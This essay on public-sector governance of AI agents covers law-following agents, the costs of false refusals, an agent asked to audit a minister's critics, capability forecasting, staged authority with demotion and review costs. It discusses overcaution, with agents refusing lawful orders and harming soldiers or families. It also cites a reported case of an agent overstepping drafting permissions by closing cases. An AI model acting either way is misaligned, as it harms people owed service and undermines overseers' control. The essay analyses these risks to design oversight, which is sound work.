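Elected legislators make the law, and a minister's own election doesn't entitle the minister to break it. This is why *Law-Following AI* prefers legal limits to limits based on a company's own values, such as the restrictions in vendors' usage terms. To reduce any one judge's power, it suggests that randomly chosen panels could settle disputes about the law that governs AI agents.

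The better answer, though, is that a minister who thinks the agent is wrong to refuse can ask an official to do the task and take responsibility for it. That leaves elected leaders with as much power as they have now, as long as the agency still employs people who can do the work. This approach also works only where the law deserves obedience, because a law-following agent in a dictatorship would reliably report dissidents.

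### The cost of too much caution

A system that wrongly refuses an order can do as much harm as one that wrongly obeys. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe an autonomous weapon that refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. A benefits agent that withholds a new payment because it suspects the payment is unlawful could leave families without money. Refusals could also be unfair if an agent learns that men commit more violent crime and therefore turns down their requests more often.

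Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so false alarms would outnumber real cases, as with alerts about market abuse. Suppose an agency's AI agents receive 10,000 instructions a year, five of them unlawful. If the agents stop 90% of the unlawful instructions and 1% of the lawful ones, they will stop four or five unlawful instructions and about 100 lawful ones.

How much this matters depends on what follows a refusal. If a lawyer reviews each one within an hour, the agency spends about 100 hours a year to catch four or five unlawful orders, which seems worthwhile. But an hour is too long to wait if the agent controls a weapon or an emergency shutdown. Agencies should therefore test how often a system refuses lawful orders and how often it obeys unlawful ones. Where delay is dangerous, they should limit refusal to a short list of serious violations.

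### Who is responsible?

Schmitz and Bryson object to giving AI systems any legal or moral responsibility. People respond to punishment because they value their freedom, their jobs and their limited time, but an operator can delete or rewrite whatever makes a digital system respond to a penalty. Treating the system as responsible therefore creates what they call an "ethics sink", in which blame reaches no one who could change their behaviour. Some participants at the 2025 workshop likewise feared that the "legal actor" idea would draw attention away from developers.

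*Law-Following AI* answers that an agent's duties would be in addition to those of its developers and users, who would have to ensure that it follows the law. Hernandez Delgado also finds the legal form workable, because Spain already lets authorities fine investment funds that aren't legal persons. But these fines act as a deterrent because people lose money, which supports Schmitz and Bryson's point.

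Much of the dispute disappears if the law puts the duty on people, because nobody then has to decide whether software can owe a duty. A legislature could get the same refusals by forbidding agencies to use an agent that hasn't been shown to refuse certain orders, and by holding a named official responsible for checking.

### An order to audit the minister's critics

Suppose a tax authority uses an AI agent to open audits. A minister's aide tells it to audit 40 named people this month. All 40 have publicly criticised the minister, and the aide gives no tax reason for the audits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that an agent loyal only to its superiors could target opponents in this way and leave no record of a conscious decision for the victims to challenge.

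Since 1998, it has been a crime in the United States for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask an IRS officer or employee, directly or indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. An officer or employee who receives such a request must report it to the tax inspector general. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so the law may not cover a request sent to one. A court might treat such a request as an indirect request to the people who run the agent, but if none of them sees it, nobody has a duty to report it. Congress could fix this with a short amendment.

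The agent could respond in four ways:

| Response | If the order is unlawful | If there is a good tax reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It opens no audits | Tax evasion continues until a person steps in | The aide can quietly try someone else |
| Ask for written authority | Someone has to sign the order | The audits start a few days late | A loyal official may sign |
| Notify an inspector general | An outsider can investigate | An innocent aide comes under suspicion | The inspector general can't stop the audits |
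| Comply and keep a permanent log | The critics face audits, but evidence survives | The audits start at once | Someone has to read the log, and the harm comes first |

Carrying out the order and logging it is the worst choice here. An audit can put an innocent person through months of worry and accountants' fees, and it may silence other critics long before anyone reads the log. Waiting a few days does little harm, because a tax debt can usually still be collected a week later.

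Asking for written authority is a good first step, but an unlawful order is still unlawful when signed. The agent should put the audits on hold and ask a senior tax official outside the minister's office for a tax reason for each name. If the official supplies evidence for three of the 40, those three audits can go ahead under that official's name. The agent should refuse the other 37 and automatically send the order to the inspector general, so that the aide can't just try again elsewhere. It should also log everything, including the original message, where neither the minister nor the agent can alter it.

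Automatic reporting makes sense for this order because the rule covers only cases where a politician's office names people to audit. It would make less sense to report every instruction that an agent finds legally doubtful, since most of those reports would be false alarms and the inspector general would soon stop reading them.

An aide could also target the critics without naming them, by telling the agent to give priority to people who earn money from newsletters and public speaking. This would sound like an ordinary compliance campaign but cover most of the critics. The agent might have no way to recognise the purpose, and a human official might not either.

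The pattern of audits could still reveal that critics were targeted. If the authority audits 0.5% of taxpayers, the expected number of audits among 40 critics is 0.2, and the probability of three or more by chance is about 0.1%. Critics who earn money from writing may have complicated taxes, so an outside auditor should compare them with similar taxpayers who haven't criticised anyone. The auditor would need a complete record of whom the agent audited and which instruction led to each audit.

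## How should an agency plan for systems more capable than today's?

The safeguards described so far suit systems an agency can buy and test now. AI models change faster than an agency can secure budgets and approvals, so a plan written today will mostly apply to systems nobody at the agency has seen.

### Five doublings in one budget cycle

US agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. Brookings points out that they therefore have to forecast what AI will be able to do, and that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

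METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon": the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that on mostly software tasks this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over one budget cycle, that gives

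18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The budget then has to last through the fiscal year, which ends 30 months after planning began. By that point, the multiple would be over 300.

Small differences in the growth rate matter a great deal here. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At one doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold over a budget cycle. The recent rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

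Cotra's own forecast shows why this is hard for planners. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and the guess looked much too low. It now looks rather good against METR's figure of 27 hours, though the comparison is loose because that figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. An agency that rewrote its plan after every such surprise would have little time for other work.

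### Licensing may not follow the software trend

An official at the invented inspectorate can decide a licence file in two hours without any tool. To take over that decision, a system would need to be right far more than half the time, have the facts, and be allowed by law to decide. The length of the task can't be the obstacle, because models could already handle software tasks longer than two hours by the end of 2025.

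METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and training by reward works best on such tasks. METR also tried some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an operator's safety plan is adequate partly calls for judgement too, while checking whether the gas test is in date is much more like a software task.

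Work inside companies also seems to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate and finds that the lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the benchmark lengths from a different index of ability, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

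Forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in spring 2026 when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming it happens this century.

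The inspectorate can't settle this, but it can make a forecast for its own work by running the same 300 test files on each new leading model. After a year it would have a trend for licensing. Marking the results would take perhaps a week each time.

It can also request money for a task rather than a named product, so that the budget doesn't depend on the forecast. A line for "deciding licences and testing the tools that help" would still apply if the agency changed models, which may not be true of a line for a named product. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress, whom Will quotes, calls AI "more like a utility than a capital investment". The US government's Technology Modernization Fund provides flexible money and has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But agencies have to submit detailed multi-year plans to get the money and are generally expected to repay it, which brings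 back some of the rigidity the fund was meant to avoid.

### The dispute over pace

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that agencies that adopt AI too slowly now will end up adopting it recklessly. Private firms adopt AI faster than the US government does, and the gap keeps growing because firms that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. The government then becomes too weak to oversee them. Eventually, after a crisis or conspicuous failure, agencies that have delayed for years adopt AI in a hurry, with little testing, few experts and perhaps only one or two suppliers left to bargain with. By then the systems are also more capable, so mistakes do more damage.

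Critics reply that an agency that can't work without AI will be reluctant to restrict the companies that supply it, and that government contracts give those companies more money to build dangerous systems faster. They also argue that a lack of will may be holding back AI regulation, which better software wouldn't fix, and that a more effective government isn't always good for the people it governs. Finally, they object that the argument's central claim, that gradual adoption is much safer than a sudden rush, is presented without evidence.

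Dependence is a serious worry for an agency that regulates AI companies. Vaintrob would answer that a government with no experts of its own is even easier for those companies to influence. That is probably true, but it is a stronger reason to hire experts than to buy software. Vaintrob also concedes that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks and more eager to automate.

The earlier cases somewhat support Vaintrob's view on gradual adoption. Robodebt and MiDAS replaced human work quickly and on a large scale, while Amsterdam dropped Smart Check after a short trial. These three cases can't prove much, since they differed in many other ways. Something like the rush that Vaintrob feared has begun without a crisis. The US Transportation and Agriculture Departments lost staff and then looked to AI to fill the gap.

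Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, worries that sensible safeguards can become rigid as they pass down a hierarchy (*AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, 2024). The US law on government information security offers about 300 controls, and a software team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its system. But managers at several levels have to approve the launch, most of them can't judge which controls matter, and it is safer for each of them to demand too many than too few. As a result, teams routinely have to implement all 300, which adds months or years and leaves less time for the testing that would make the software secure.

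Pahlka feared the same outcome from the Biden administration's AI rules. The Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and a literal reading of the rules would have let people opt out of having machines read their envelopes. If public consultation took as long as ordinary rulemaking, about four years on average, any AI system would be out of date before an agency could use it. Pahlka recommends fewer orders from above and more people who understand the work and are allowed to use their judgement.

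The examples are persuasive about how a bureaucracy can behave, but later events went differently. The Trump administration replaced those rules with looser ones, and Brookings still found that agencies had left out required information for most of the high-impact uses they had deployed. This fits better with Vaintrob's warning that agencies without the capacity to comply will drop burdensome safeguards, especially in a crisis. Both failures can happen in one government, where a timid office applies every rule to a harmless tool while another, under political pressure, runs a face-matching app without finishing the assessment.

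Both writers would therefore want a few strong safeguards and enough staff to carry them out. Vaintrob adds that nobody has a single control over how fast government adopts AI. But an agency can set the pace for each task, moving quickly where it can check the results and undo mistakes.

### Five stages of authority

An agency can give a system more authority in stages, each with its own test. The table applies this approach to the inspectorate's licensing tool. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real agency would have to choose its own before seeing any results.

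| Stage | Permissions | Entry test | Undoing a mistake | Step back if | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Reads the file and writes a summary that only the official sees | Omits no more key facts than officials do on 300 old files | Official discards the draft | Spot checks find a key fact missing from over 2% of summaries | Rerun the 300 files |
| 2. Recommend | Also proposes approval or refusal | Errs no more often than officials in a silent trial | Official decides otherwise | Reviewers catch under half of planted errors | Rerun the files and a short silent trial |
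| 3. Act with approval | Enters a pending decision but can't issue it | Officials using the tool err no more often than officials without it | Official rejects the pending entry | Rechecks show more errors than without the tool | Return to stage 2 until the new version passes |
| 4. Act with later review | Issues up to 30 routine renewals a day, each effective after five working days | At most 10 of 1,000 renewals wrong at stage 3, and a successful drill in reversing them | Official cancels the renewal before it takes effect | Two of a week's 20 randomly rechecked renewals are wrong | New version gets one renewal in ten, with approval, for a month |
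| 5. Act alone | Issues routine renewals that take effect at once | A year at stage 4 without stepping back, and legal advice that the law allows it | Official reopens the licence and sends an inspector | Same limit, which stops the tool automatically | Same as stage 4, with the old version kept ready |

At stage 4, officials would review renewals during the five-day delay. At stage 5, they would review only the random sample and complaints. The agency would grant authority separately for each task, so the same model could act alone on kitchen renewals but only make recommendations on new chemical plants. An agent that supervises firms or other systems would also have to pass the tests described earlier for that role.

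The stages vary both how much a system does without a person and what it can affect. Safin and Balta (2026) separate these two properties, which are easy to confuse, in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They point out that an action's reversibility depends on the action itself. An official's approval does not make a payment easier to recover. An agency can make many actions reversible by having the system write to a pending record first, as at stage 3, or by delaying the effect, as at stage 4.

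An agency should be slow to give an AI tool more responsibility and quick to take it away. Someone outside the project should sign off on each promotion, while the official in charge of the tool should be able to demote it in minutes without asking anyone. Demotion works only if enough staff can still do the work themselves, and the fallback drill is meant to keep them in practice.

Under the weekly limit at stages 4 and 5, the tool stops if a check of 20 random files finds two or more errors. If 1% of renewals are normally wrong, this will happen in about 1.7% of weeks, so a false alarm will stop the tool roughly once a year. If a fault pushes the error rate to 20%, the check has a 93% chance of detecting it in the first week.

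### What governments tell agencies about agents

Official guidance from 2026 agrees with much of this, although governments were late to start writing it. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), whose members come from governments in several parts of the world, writes in *Governing with agentic AI* that agents' abilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

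The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy, using a meeting as the example. At the first level, software suggests times; at the second, it drafts the invitation; at the third, it sends the invitation; and at the fourth, it reschedules the meeting when people's plans change. The guide recommends that agents start with permission only to read and draft, and gain more permissions as experience grows. A person should confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends something out, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. The guide also calls for experts to do the agent's work by hand occasionally for comparison, and for a stop switch outside the agent's control.

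In one of Canada's illustrations, an agent that is only supposed to draft replies starts closing people's cases during a busy period, because the ticketing system marks a case as resolved after certain actions. The same thing could happen at the inspectorate if saving a draft letter automatically changed the status of a licence. Its staff should test what each permission does in the real software rather than rely on its label.

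In June, the Australian government's digital agency added a section on AI agents to its technical standard for AI (DTA, 2026). Agencies must make a person accountable for what agents decide. A person must also either take part in the process or watch it and be able to intervene. Agencies must plan stop switches and automatic rollback, and monitor agents for drift away from their goals and for actions outside their permissions. They may not go beyond early experiments until they have confirmed that their data are good enough for the agent's level of autonomy.

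The cyber-security agencies of several countries are more cautious. They jointly advise starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks, according to a summary by Britain's agency in New Business. This advice would rule out stages 4 and 5 for most licences today.

These documents give better guidance on setting permissions and stopping a system than on expanding its authority. They leave the agency to decide how accurate a system must be before it gets more authority, and what result should cause it to lose that authority. Canada tells departments to reassess an agent when its tools, data, permissions or scope change, but doesn't list changes to the model, which a vendor is most likely to replace. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the Australian state of New South Wales, is more useful here because it says agencies should watch for model upgrades,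 set thresholds for failure, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right unit. At first, an expert could confirm each choice. As accuracy improved, the organisation dropped this step and referred only low-confidence items to an expert. A misdirected email does little harm, since the recipient can forward it. The same design would be risky for licensing decisions, because no expert would review mistakes the system made with high confidence. Safin and Balta give no figure for how accurate the system had to be before the step was dropped.

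### What the last step costs

Suppose the inspectorate moves its whole licensing tool to the last stage and stops reviewing. In the earlier example, with review, 295 of the year's 10,000 decisions were wrong. Without it, 500 are wrong, or 205 more. If the review costs $300,000 a year, it pays for itself once the average wrong decision costs more than

$300,000 ÷ 205 ≈ $1,460.

At $80,000 an official, $300,000 pays for about 37 minutes of review per file. If officials need a full hour to catch 60% of the errors, the review costs $480,000 and the break-even point rises to about $2,340. A workshop that closes for a month because of a wrongful refusal would lose more than either break-even figure, and so would the neighbours of a plant that leaks. But if the inspectorate refuses a renewal by mistake and corrects the error the next day, the error might cost $200.

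The average also doesn't show how much the error rate varies between files. Suppose 6,000 of the files are routine renewals, on which the tool is wrong 1% of the time, and the other 4,000 contain the remaining 440 errors.

| | Errors without review | Errors with review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 routine renewals | 60 | 83 | $180,000 |
| 4,000 other files | 440 | 212 | $120,000 |

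Review of the renewals makes things worse, as it did with the most accurate tool in the earlier example. With c again the catch rate and f the rate of wrongful overturning, review reduces errors only when the tool's error rate is above

f ÷ (c + f) = 0.01 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.6%.

So the inspectorate does best by reviewing only the 4,000 other files. It then makes about 272 wrong decisions instead of 295 and saves $180,000. Rechecking 20 random renewals a week would reduce that saving by about $50,000.

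This assumes that the tool stays as accurate as it was in testing. If the vendor releases one faulty update that makes 20% of a month's decisions wrong, the tool gets 167 of that month's roughly 833 files wrong instead of the usual 42. With no review, the year's total of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 625. With full review, it rises from 295 to about 344, if officials catch the new errors as often as the old ones. Full review then prevents 281 wrong decisions, and the break-even point falls to about $1,070.

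These totals understate how much the update weakens the case for letting the system act alone, because they assume that somebody notices the fault after a month. A reviewer who sees the same odd refusal for the third time in a morning will probably tell someone. Without reviewers or random checks, the fault could last until operators complain. If that took a year, 2,000 decisions would be wrong.

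Releasing the update to one file in ten takes much less work than reviewing everything. The faulty version would then handle about 83 files in its first month and get about 17 wrong. If officials approve those 83 decisions by hand, as the staged plan requires, they will see that something is badly wrong before the update affects the other files. The agency can stage the release this way only if its contract lets it keep the old version running.

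### Preparations for slow and fast progress

Since the forecasts are so far apart, the inspectorate should start with work that is useful whichever is right.

| Preparation | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Test files with agreed answers | Find faults in the current tool | Show within days how a new model performs |
| Complete, searchable licence records | Save officials time | Give agents reliable facts to work from |
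| Logs that no agent can change | Help to settle appeals | Help staff find and reverse many mistakes at once |
| The right to keep an old version or leave | Holds down the price | Makes it possible to switch in weeks |
| Officials who still decide some files unaided | Cover an outage | Take work back when a tool loses authority |
| A legal list of decisions a system may make | Prevents unlawful automation now | Avoids a hasty reading of the law in an emergency |

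Vaintrob also proposes emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis. One objection is that outsiders would still need approvals, contracts and training, which may take as long as the crisis lasts. The inspectorate could shorten this delay by signing the agreement and finishing the security checks in advance, and by having the same experts help with an ordinary test each year so that they know the files.

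Some agencies have started this groundwork. At the October conference that Will covered, Joe Croghan of the US National Institutes of Health said his institute is building shared systems for applying policies, data rules and spending limits to AI, because doing it later would be "like herding cats". The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. It goes without some new abilities as a result, but its staff know what they are testing.

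Signing a long contract for a single model, or cutting reviewers before the tool's track record justifies its authority, will work out badly if the forecast is wrong. Keeping reviewers a year longer than necessary would waste $300,000, but if the inspectorate lets them go too early, it may need six years to train senior replacements.

### Decisions to keep with people anyway

Some decisions should stay with people even if a system makes fewer mistakes:

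- Which errors to tolerate. Someone has to decide how many honest operators may face a needless inspection to prevent one explosion. No test result contains the answer, and voters can hold a minister responsible for it.
- Whether to adopt a rule. A model can draft it and estimate its effects, but the public should be able to argue with the people who choose it and remove them.
- The most severe uses of force and punishment, such as prosecuting someone, entering a home or permanently taking away a livelihood. The person affected should be able to face someone who had the authority to decide otherwise.
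- Exceptions out of mercy. An official who lets a widow keep a late licence application alive is departing from the rule on purpose, and should take responsibility for it.
- How much authority the AI has. A system shouldn't promote itself, set its own thresholds or choose who audits it.

Some evidence suggests that people care about this. Brookings reports that people prefer to deal with a person when a decision is consequential or subjective. In a survey of more than 13,000 air travellers, views of US airport security had improved because staff communicated better, rather than because face recognition had shortened the queues. Safin and Balta cite research in which people thought a decision left entirely to AI was less fair than one involving an official, and trusted the responsible official less as a result.

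People's preference for human decision-makers is a weaker reason to keep them than accountability, since it may change as people get used to AI. Many applicants would also rather get a correct answer today than wait three months for a sympathetic one. A person who merely signs off on the system's decisions doesn't make them more accurate or give applicants a real hearing.

Keeping a decision with people can also lead to more mistakes. The inspectorate's tool recommends refusing 1,500 applications a year. If officials deciding alone got 5% of those wrong and a future system got 1% wrong, leaving the decisions to officials would mean 60 more mistakes a year. The inspectorate could avoid many of these with the method described earlier, in which the official reaches a view before seeing the system's answer.
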